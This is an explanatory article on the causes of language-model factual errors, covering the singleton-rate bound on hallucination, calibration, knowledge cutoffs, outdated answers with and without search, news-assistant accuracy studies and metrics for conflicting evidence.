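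A version of the theorem for questions works the same way. Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. Leaving out 29 February, one date is right and 364 are wrong. Nothing the model has learned separates the right date from the others, so its average error rate on the test is no better than one half. Doubling that gives 1, so the model should get nearly every such birthday wrong. This is as expected, since a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The theorem is useful because it covers other errors too. Spelling, for instance, follows patterns that a model can learn, so err_iiv can be close to zero and the model can avoid nearly all misspellings.

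### Why pretraining produces calibration

The statements that the model would accept make up some share of its output and some share of real text, and δ is the difference between the two shares. If the shares are 80% and 70%, δ is 0.1. Requiring a small δ is weaker than requiring calibration in the usual sense, because δ compares only two totals.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that is higher when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted statements by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still add up to 1. For a factor very close to 1, the penalty changes at a rate of exactly δ. In the example, where δ is 0.1, a factor slightly below 1 would reduce the penalty. If the model is flexible and has trained for long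 enough, training should already have made this easy improvement.

Measurements of real models mostly agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many models with further training were overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, the tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Neither study measured δ, so they support this step only indirectly.

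A poorly calibrated model is not guaranteed to make errors, but it may still make them. Suppose further training makes a model give a single date, with complete confidence, for each birthday it has never encountered. For these questions δ is close to 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees errors, yet the model is still wrong 364 times out of 365. If the training instead makes it reply "I don't know", δ is again close to 1, but the model makes no errors.

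### Counting the facts that appear once

The main theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Each question has a list of possible answers, and chance alone decides which one is correct, independently of every other question. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. The training text consists of N examples, each of which pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A singleton is a question that appears with an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

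err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. The quantity min|E| is the number of wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The 2 above it is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The next term allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training text, and it shrinks as N grows; ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap.

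The singleton rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how often something new will turn up. If you shuffle 100 statements about birthdays and look at the last one, the chance that none of the other 99 is about the same person is exactly the share of statements whose subject appears only once. A 101st statement from the same source would be compared with 100 others instead of 99, which makes little difference, so that share is a good estimate of the chance that it will be about someone new.

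The model has no information about the answers to questions that the training text never answers. Because these answers had no influence on training, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats them as if they were drawn at random afterwards. The model's judgements cannot depend on them, so on average it does no better than a coin toss on the test. Doubling the coin toss's error rate of 1/2 gives 1, so the model gets nearly all of these questions wrong, and they make up a share of about sr.

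The unavoidable errors are therefore about facts the model has never encountered, and the number of facts that appear once only indicates how many of those there are. The paper's abstract is less precise, because it attributes "unavoidable errors" to the one-off details themselves. A birth date that appears in a single obituary counts towards sr, but a model with a perfect memory would get it right. Real models also fail to store or recall many facts they have encountered, which causes errors beyond those in the theorem.

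The quantity sr is a share of statements rather than of people or facts. Suppose that 20 people appear once each in the 100 statements and eight people appear ten times each. Then 20 of the 28 people, or 71%, are singletons, but sr is only 0.20. The error rate also gives more weight to people who come up more often. Kalai and colleagues suggest that errors may be even more common when users' questions differ from the training text, but that depends on how they differ. Users should expect more errors if they ask mainly about obscure people and fewer if they ask about celebrities.

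### The bound in numbers

The table shows the bound for three sizes of training set, assuming that 20% of the training examples about birthdays are singletons and that each question has 364 wrong answers.

| | N = 10,000 | N = 1 million | N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate, sr | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2/min\|E\| = 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.903 | 0.118 | 0.015 |
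| Minimum error rate | −0.71 − δ | 0.08 − δ | 0.18 − δ |

With 100 million examples and a δ of 0.02, at least 16% of the model's responses about birthdays are wrong. With 10,000 examples, the minimum is below zero and so gives no information. Even if δ is zero, the minimum becomes positive only at around 330,000 examples. In smaller samples, the proof cannot guarantee any errors because its allowance for luck is too large, but this does not mean that models trained on less text make fewer errors.

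Kalai and colleagues also proved that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. They describe a perfectly calibrated procedure whose error rate, again with a probability of at least 99%, satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E| is the number of wrong answers to whichever question has the most. In the birthday example with 100 million examples, this comes to about 0.201. So a calibrated model can have an error rate of about 20%, and none can get below 18%. Real models can do much worse, because the procedure has a perfect memory. It reproduces every answer that it has encountered. For any other question, it says "I don't know" as often as real text would and otherwise picks an answer at random.

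This procedure also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text might not be enough. A calibrated model says it as often as the writers of that text did in response to a given question. But the writers may have known birthdays that the model has not learned, so matching their replies would not teach it to abstain on the birthdays it is missing.

### Capitals, birthdays and invented references

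Country capitals fit the theory well. They all appear many times in the training text, so sr is zero and the theorem does not require any errors, and models rarely make any. Birthdays fit too. Many documents mention Einstein's, but a private person's may appear in one obituary or nowhere.

A substantial share of facts probably appears only once, even in a training set that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers deliberately remove duplicate documents, and that in many collections with a long tail, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, are full of details that nobody repeats. These points don't measure the singleton rate, and outsiders cannot calculate it for the leading models because the training text is secret.

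Few references to books and articles should be singletons, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, indexes copy them, and other authors cite them. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause of error, a poor model. If even the best model of a given type would often fail the test of judgement, every model of that type must make errors when it generates text, however much data it has.

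Their example is a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are "out of" both times, so the model gives "her mind" the same probability in both sentences and must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have subtler weaknesses. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have room for every title because its parameters have so much else to store. A database built from the same training text would not have this problem, which is a good reason to look references up.

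The second cause makes the theory hard to refute with examples, because it can explain errors about common facts, while the first can explain errors about rare ones. The claim that errors increase with the singleton rate is easier to test, but testing it requires control over how often each fact appears in training.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

The *Nature* paper cites *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) as follow-up evidence. A monofact is a fact that appears once. Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They changed how often records repeated, which varied the share that appeared once from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line,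 from about 0% to about 50%.

A rise to only 50% is compatible with a minimum error rate close to sr, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which increased as the share of monofacts rose. Miao and Kearns also found that the slope varied considerably between models and datasets, so they use the theorem as a qualitative guide.

They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, and more monofacts again led to more false statements. Next they deliberately made calibration worse by repeating some of the examples. In one run with T5-Small, when they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training, false statements fell by about 40% and accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. With the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. Worse calibration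 can therefore come with fewer errors, as the theorem allows, but it does not guarantee them.

The 40% reduction may also matter less to users than it seems. Miao and Kearns counted false statements in text that the models generated without being asked a question, and they attribute the reduction to the models producing well-learned facts more often. Someone who asks about a particular obscure person cannot benefit from a model producing facts about other people more often.

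Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors in theory either. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, worked in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where the model is not asked questions and cannot abstain. They proved that any model that sometimes generates statements absent from its training text will almost certainly generate false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If so, a model that spreads its probability widely will mostly generate false statements, and one that concentrates it on a single unseen statement will almost always pick a false one.

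That premise is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that some unseen statements have a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should produce one discovery for every false statement. For an unknown birthday, where the chance is 1 in 365, it would produce one correct date for every 364 wrong ones.

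To test this, they trained gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, to propose a material's formula from a description of its properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. On materials held back from the same database, a higher share led to more correct new formulas and more wrong ones. In tests on materials added to the database later, the number of correct formulas still rose with this share when they kept the number of different combinations fixed, so variety alone does not explain the result. The relationship disappeared when the model went through the second stage of training data three or five times, which also made its calibration worse. Only an exact match with the recorded material counted as correct, so some of the "wrong" formulas may be for materials that also fit the description.

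All these experiments used either very simple models or extra training on small, specialised datasets. They support the direction of the relationship, but nobody has yet used the singleton rate of a real pretraining collection to predict how often a large model is wrong.

### Why the theorem does not make errors inevitable

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, rejects the conclusion that AI systems will always hallucinate and gives a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it can look up or calculate and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of human text, since people don't write "I don't know" that often, but few users would mind.

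Developers can train a model to behave more like this after pretraining. The two Gemini 4 models with very low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience show that a system can lack many facts without inventing them. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that other models keep guessing because common tests reward it.

Retrieval can also help avoid these errors, because the theorem limits what a model can learn from its N training examples, and a fetched obituary provides additional information. But to decide when to search or abstain, a system must identify which of its answers are doubtful. The singleton rate cannot do this because it describes a whole category of facts. A developer who knew that sr was 0.20 for birthdays could expect about a fifth of a pretrained model's answers to be wrong, but would not know which ones.

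The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that facts never change. Errors in the text would only add to the model's mistakes. Changing facts can cause mistakes that the singleton rate does not reflect, because an outdated fact, such as the name of a former transport minister, can appear many times in the training text.

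## Recent facts and facts that change

A model that answers from training alone can get a transport minister's name wrong in three ways. The minister may have taken office after the knowledge cutoff, so no training document mentions the appointment. The minister may have taken office shortly before the cutoff, so only a few documents mention the appointment. Or many documents may name the new minister but even more name the predecessor, and the model gives the predecessor's name.

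Few training documents mention a minister's appointment if it happened shortly before the cutoff. Journalists and encyclopedia editors will keep writing about the minister for years, so a model with a later cutoff will have more to learn from. Until then, a larger model or a search will help, as with the birth date in the obituary.

Outdated answers don't fit this account. Suppose that 3,000 training documents name the current minister and 30,000 name the predecessor. Judging by the document counts of Kandpal and colleagues, 3,000 should often be enough for a large model to learn a name. But if the model's probabilities followed the mixture of documents, it would name the predecessor ten times as often as the current minister, and more text with the same mixture would not change that. The model also has to learn which name is newer and to answer with it. Until it does, its probabilities will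 concentrate on one wrong name instead of spreading over many answers, as they may for an unknown birth date.

Similarly, some events after the cutoff make the training text out of date, while others are only missing from it. The text has no death toll for an earthquake that strikes after the cutoff, and a model can learn to say that it doesn't know. But if a minister resigns after the cutoff, the text still gives that minister's name, with nothing to indicate that it is no longer right.

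### How knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Developers usually give a single cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but that knowledge tends to run out gradually. The effective cutoff, the date after which the knowledge becomes patchy, is often earlier than the stated one.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 100 million statements from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of 1 June 2024. An earlier project had collected them by asking GPT-4.1 for facts about one subject, then about every new subject in its answers, and so on. The statements include 232 death dates in 2024, which become much scarcer as the year goes on, with fewer than 20 in June and the following months. Dated facts of all kinds peak at 2020, four years before the cutoff, as one would expect if documents about a year keep accumulating long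 after it ends. The death dates are only a rough guide, because about a quarter of the statements the team sampled from the whole collection were not clearly true.

### Estimating a cutoff from news events

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated effective cutoffs by asking models about dated news events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from the stories, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, about seven for each week. One asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The researchers rejected questions that a model could answer without any news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

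Each model answers every question without searching and is told to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. A second model scores the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the reference. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The team then puts the scores in date order and runs an algorithm called PELT, which looks for sudden changes in the average. It divides the series into segments to minimise the sum of the scores' squared deviations from their segment averages, plus a penalty for each break. For example, the ten invented scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 have an average of 1, and their squared deviations from it add up to 8. With a break after the fifth score, the two averages are 1.8 and 0.2, and the squared deviations add up to only 1.6. If the penalty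 is 2 per break, the total is 3.6, which is less than 8, so the algorithm keeps the break. A second break would add 2 and could save at most 1.6, so the algorithm doesn't add one.

The results, from late 2025, cover 35 models. The table gives seven of them.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breaks in the scores | Average score before the first break (0–2) | Refusals after the last break |
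|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 1.46 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | 1.56 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 0.36 | 13% |
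| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. For 17 of these, the last break came in an earlier month than the stated cutoff, and the median gap across all 23 was three months. The stated date is therefore slightly too late for most models and much too late for a few. For example, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, stops answering reliably ten months before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found no stated date for the other 12 models, and they found two dates about five months apart for Jamba Large.

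A model can also know less about some periods before its stated cutoff, which a single date doesn't show. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. It refused to answer nearly half of the questions about the middle period, although those events all happened before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have had one main round of pretraining that ended in early 2023, and a more selective update later.

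Their table casts doubt on this explanation. Eleven models from nine developers have their first break in the last two weeks of February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine companies finished a round of training then. The questions may become harder at that point, or the text collections that many developers use may contain fewer news articles from later dates. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 and GPT-4o show no break there. The breaks near the end of each model's knowledge vary much more between models, so they are better evidence about the individual models.

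Refusals also complicate estimates of a model's knowledge cutoff. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, and the model's score will then drop at that date even if it has some later knowledge. Lucky guesses matter less, since one model that answered 252 questions about events after its cutoff got full marks on only 20.

The last column of the table, which matters most for users, shows how often each model declined to answer questions about events after its last break. GPT-4o declined 99% of them, while Gemma 3 4B declined 13% and guessed at most of the rest. Models can evidently learn to abstain on events after the cutoff, but LLMLagBench makes this fairly easy because many of its questions mention a date, unlike a question such as "Who is the transport minister?"

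Testing a model is a better way to find its cutoff than asking it. When asked, Grok 4 gave a date more than a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave one two years too early. A likely reason is that models learn to talk about dates in a later stage of training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo 2, an open model, through its training. After pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version gave different years for ten prompts about the current year, averaging 2016. After training on example conversations, it always gave 2023, the most frequent year in those examples. A model may therefore repeat an old date from its example conversations even if its other knowledge is more recent.

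### When the older answer dominates

To study superseded answers separately, researchers need facts that changed before the model's cutoff. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) draws such facts from three dated collections: updates to Amazon's cloud products, updates to Microsoft's cloud products, and disease outbreak reports from the World Health Organization (WHO). One question asks how far back customers can retrieve data through part of Amazon's call-centre software. For each of 12 models, the correct answer is the newest one in the documents dated before that model's stated cutoff. The benchmark, evolveQA, has up to 922 questions, depending on the cutoff. A control set covers unchanged facts from the same collections.

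Models answered each question both as an open question and as multiple choice. They got 12% to 51% of the open questions right and 53% to 76% of the multiple-choice ones. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, which did best on the open questions in all three collections.

| Collection | Open, changed facts | Open, unchanged facts | Multiple choice, changed facts | Multiple choice, unchanged facts |
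|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30% | 55% | 60% | 82% |
| Microsoft | 29% | 50% | 68% | 77% |
| WHO | 51% | 71% | 73% | 86% |

GPT-5-mini's accuracy on open questions was 20 to 26 percentage points lower for changed facts than for unchanged ones. Nakshatri and colleagues also used a second model to classify the wrong answers. Between 23% and 54% of all answers to open questions were wrong but had once been correct, and these outdated answers were more common than completely wrong ones.

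The researchers conclude that models often store the newer answer but fail to recall it. They took questions to which a model had given an outdated answer and tested whether it could pick the right answer from four options. On average, it did so in 32% of cases for the WHO reports, 41% for Microsoft and 45% for Amazon. Some of this success could come from guessing, which would be right 25% of the time if done at random. Some answers are also easier to guess, because cloud companies tend to raise their limits and a model could choose the largest number without having learned about any change. Accuracy fell when the options included older answers, by 15% for GPT-4.1-mini on the Amazon and WHO questions. Models probably do store some of the newer answers, but these results don't establish how many.

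evolveQA treats everything before a model's stated cutoff as something the model had a chance to learn, but in LLMLagBench the scores of Llama 4 Scout, one of the 12 models, fell for events in March 2024, five months before its stated cutoff. If a limit changed in June 2024, the model's training data may include few documents with the new figure, or none. Nakshatri and colleagues checked that stated cutoffs match what a model has encountered, but only for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the errors they attribute to conflicting answers may therefore come from sparse training data about recent changes.

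In evolveQA, telling the model today's date generally did not help, although adding details of the product and the feature in question raised accuracy by up to 11 points. Experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest why. They asked models for the current year and also inferred it from verb tense. A model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", and the first year for which it favours "is" or "will" indicates which year it treats as the present. In 13 models with only pretraining, this year was within about ten months of the cutoff on average. When the researchers gave models a different date in the instructions, the stated year changed to match it in 94.6% of trials, but the year implied by verb tense did so in only 1.7%. A model can thus repeat the date it is given while still following the patterns in its training text. The experiment measured grammar rather than factual answers, so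 it supports this explanation only by analogy.

### Superseded medical guidance

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical guidelines, seems to find the opposite. The researchers compared successive versions of guidelines on the same topic from the same organisation and found 721 differences. They turned each difference into a multiple-choice question whose options were the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". Each question names the year of the guideline, so the researchers could change the year to ask about the older version.

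Models did much better when the question named the current guideline than when it named the older one. Asked about the current guideline, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. On questions about the older guideline, each model's accuracy was only 25% to 54% of its accuracy on current guidance. In evolveQA, by contrast, models gave old answers when they should have given new ones.

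The results conflict partly because the question formats differ. The medical test uses only multiple choice, and the models in evolveQA also picked the current answer more than half the time when it was among the options. Nobody has asked these models the medical questions in open-ended form, where they might well give the older recommendations.

Accuracy also depends on how old the "current" answer is. In the medical test, the newer guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, so many had been in print for years before the models' training ended. Doctors and researchers had time to cite them, and the newer recommendation may have appeared more often in the training text than the older one. Most of Amazon's and Microsoft's updates are more recent relative to the training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined steadily for newer guidelines, which they attribute to fewer documents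 discussing them.

Accuracy did not drop sharply at the cutoff, which is odd if the test measures recall, because a model can't have memorised a guideline that appeared after its training ended. Its training data may have included the clinical trials behind the new recommendation, or the model may have ruled out the other options by medical reasoning. Either would make the test a less direct measure of how well models recall the guidelines themselves.

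Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older guidance during training. But a model that retains both versions and does not use the year in the question would produce the same low scores. Another experiment supports this second explanation. The researchers took topics with exactly two guideline versions and asked whether a recommendation agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers did so in about 4% of cases and changed with no coherent pattern in 78%. In another 13%, they endorsed the newer recommendation for every year, including years before it existed.

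The two studies are therefore compatible. Models tend to give whichever answer the training text and the wording of the question favour, and a date in the question influences the choice too little. This often produces the older answer for cloud services and the newer one for established medical guidance. Someone who wants the current rule will notice only the outdated answers, but a doctor reviewing a treatment decision from 2015 needs the guidance that applied then.

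### What search repairs

A web search can make up for missing or thin coverage in the training text. But when an answer has changed, the web contains both the old answer and the new one, so the model may still have to choose between them.

*HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice with facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, such as a basketball player's team. The experiments used 10,000 of the benchmark's 96,124 questions. The researchers gave each model the current date and the date of every passage, and told it to prefer the most recent information. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by the percentage of false or misleading ones. In the remaining cases, the model said it was unsure.

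| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One current, one similar but without the answer | 93 / 4 | 90 / 5 | 80 / 4 |
| One current, one outdated, most relevant first | 83 / 10 | 68 / 17 | 56 / 22 |
| One current, one outdated, newest first | 90 / 6 | 71 / 16 | 42 / 34 |
| One current, one outdated, oldest first | 75 / 14 | 64 / 19 | 70 / 9 |

Even though the model's input always included the correct answer, replacing an unhelpful passage with an outdated one cut Llama 70B's accuracy by 10 points and more than doubled its false answers. The smaller models lost 22 to 24 points. Putting the newest passage first helped both Llama models but made Qwen much worse, so sorting the results newest first doesn't solve the problem for every model. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at comparing dates.

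Finding only an outdated answer also did more harm than finding none. When the search returned no answer, current or outdated, the models usually expressed uncertainty, but when it returned only an outdated one, they often presented it as current.

Filtering out old pages can also remove correct ones. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine over current and past versions of the articles. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they ranked older documents lower, outdated ones appeared for only 50% of questions, but current ones appeared for only 70%. A page that nobody has edited for years may still be correct, and a filter based on age will push it down too. The simulation probably exaggerates how often old versions appear, because a web search engine normally replaces its copy of a page when the page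 changes. However, outdated information on the real web comes from many sites, and some of those pages have no reliable date.

The medical study also tested GPT-5 with search. Without tools, it scored 79.7% on current guidance and 37.7% on superseded guidance in this part of the experiment. With ToolUniverse, a set of tools that includes searches of medical papers, it scored 85.3% and 51.9%. With Biomni, another such system, it improved to 43.6% on superseded guidance but fell to 76.6% on current guidance. In one failure, the system had found the right guideline, but a web search had added other documents that conflicted with it.

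### Outdated answers in consumer chatbots

The largest study of how commercial assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sources, context, and the separation of fact from opinion.

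The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 45% figure therefore counts more than factual errors. Gemini also raised it considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. The assistants were asked to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The 20% is closer to a factual error rate, but it covers invented facts and altered quotations as well as outdated information.

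Comparing questions gives a better idea of the effect of change. Excluding problems with sources, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which officials had revised repeatedly, and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Both questions ask for a single number. Other questions with high rates of problems, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, are difficult because people disagree about them, so the full ranking reflects more than the effect of change.

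Answers that rely on search can go wrong at different points. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes ChatGPT naming Francis as the current pope in May 2025, after his death and the election of Leo XIV. The page ChatGPT cited had the right name, so the error came after the search. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had reported its source correctly, but the source was a news story from 2023, and Sweden joined in 2024. To avoid the first error, a model would need to give more weight to what it has just read, and to avoid the second, it would need to give less weight to an old page.

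Assistants also named the wrong office-holders elsewhere in the study. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's account of its part in the research, mentions answers that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had succeeded him. Scholz and Stoltenberg had both held office for years, so such errors would be expected if the older answer dominates the training text.

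Assistants have improved. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round of its research. The systems of late 2026 are more capable still, so the 2025 percentages probably overstate how often they fail. But Full Fact also found outdated answers in more recent tests, and it warns that they have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements. Its fact checkers also scored whether a chatbot accounts for the possibility that its information is out of date. Asking the same questions every day is a good way to catch such errors, because an answer that was correct when the test began can become wrong before it ends.

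A system may also fail to search when it needs to, because many questions give no hint that their answer has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without search, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action. The model applied older, higher American thresholds. Its answer expressed no doubt that they were current, and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, some months after the model's knowledge cutoff. The question doesn't refer to a date, so a system that searches only when a question sounds topical would probably have given the same answer.

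### Answer keys also go out of date

The reference answers used to test models on changing facts also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) checked five popular factual benchmarks against up-to-date information and found that a considerable portion of the reference answers were outdated. If an answer key still names the previous minister, a model that names the current one is marked wrong, while a model that gives the old name is marked right. A newer model can then appear less accurate than an older one because its information is more recent.

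The studies of changing facts avoid this in different ways. LLMLagBench mainly uses questions about specific past events, whose details rarely change. evolveQA sets a separate answer key for each cutoff, and HOH updates its answers every month from new copies of Wikipedia. Automatic grading can still go wrong. Pęzik and colleagues warn that if a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and answers that he is still alive, the grader may give it a high score. Foreman died in March 2025, but the answer would have been reasonable for a model whose training ended before then.

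## Contested questions

People call questions "contested" for different reasons. Sources may contradict each other about something that anyone could look up, researchers may have found mixed results, the answer may depend on values, or somebody may be spreading a false answer on purpose. A reliable answer looks different in each case, and only some cases allow an answer key. For example, graders can check an answer about the transport minister against an up-to-date list of ministers, but they have no such list for whether voter-ID laws lower turnout.

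### Four kinds of contested question

Voter ID raises all four. Two websites may disagree about which documents a polling station accepts. At most one of their lists matches the law, and a reliable answer gives the correct list. Graders can mark that answer right or wrong, as they would for any other factual question.

Whether the requirement lowers turnout is also a question of fact, but the evidence is unsettled. To answer reliably, a system must report that studies have reached different results, explain why where it can, and state which finding has better support, if either does. Graders can check whether the answer describes each study correctly, but they can mark its overall conclusion only if experts have already agreed on what the evidence supports. Even then, the mark measures agreement with those experts.

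Whether voters should have to show ID depends on how someone weighs the risk of fraud against the risk of turning away legitimate voters. Evidence can show how large each risk is, but not how much each matters, so a yes or no answer is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Graders can still score the facts in an AI's answer, and whether it describes each position in terms its supporters would accept.

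Finally, some questions concern deliberate falsehoods, such as a forged official notice circulating online that tells voters they can use a bank card as ID. A reliable answer starts by rejecting the notice. It should not present the notice as one side of a debate, although presenting both sides is right for a question of values. Graders can score these answers, but they need rules for refusals and for answers that repeat the claim before casting doubt on it.

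Users' questions often mix facts with value judgments. The answer to "Is the new voter-ID law unfair?" depends on what the law requires, how it affects turnout and what counts as fair. A model that answered all three parts with the same confidence would either be needlessly vague about the law or present an opinion about fairness as fact.

### Whether an answer acknowledges conflicting evidence

Systems that search the web often retrieve pages that contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that this happens for about a quarter of factual questions, and proposes a way to measure whether the answer makes the contradiction clear.

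A language model splits the answer into single claims, then compares each claim with each retrieved document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of [ contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents) ]

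Suppose a system retrieves four studies of voter-ID laws, and two report lower turnout while two report no effect. The claim "voter-ID laws lower turnout" is in conflict, and its ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. The claim "some studies find lower turnout and others find no effect" is not in conflict, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. All four studies support part of this claim, so its ratio is 0. An older kind of metric, which measures only whether some document supports each claim, would give both claims full marks.

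The team checked the labelling on 2,293 examples from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Of 50 sampled errors, 28 came from wrong or outdated labels in the datasets.

They then took 100 items from a set of controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and had three models write short reports from web pages that disagreed. Without any advice about conflicts, 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were in conflict, as were 53% of GPT-5.4 Nano's and 54% of Qwen3-32B's. Telling the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by only 1 to 2 points. More detailed instructions were no better on the whole, and raised Qwen3's figure to 56%.

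The models mostly sided with the majority of the pages without mentioning the minority, so these figures don't mean that half of the claims were false, or even that they went against most of the evidence. GPT-5.4 Mini's CS-R was 0.15. Dividing this by its CS-C shows that fewer than 30% of the relevant documents contradicted the average claim in conflict.

The scores also depend on how the labeller splits sentences. A labeller can split the balanced sentence "Study A found a drop, but study B found none" into two claims, each contradicted by the other study. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed instructions, which told models to attribute each finding to its source, did not help.

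ConflictScore also treats all documents as equally reliable, which works better when evidence is unsettled than when some documents are deliberately false. If a search returned both the electoral authority's rules and the forged notice about bank cards, ConflictScore would count an unqualified statement that bank cards are not valid ID as a claim in conflict. An answer that reported "conflicting information" would score better, even though it would help the voter less.

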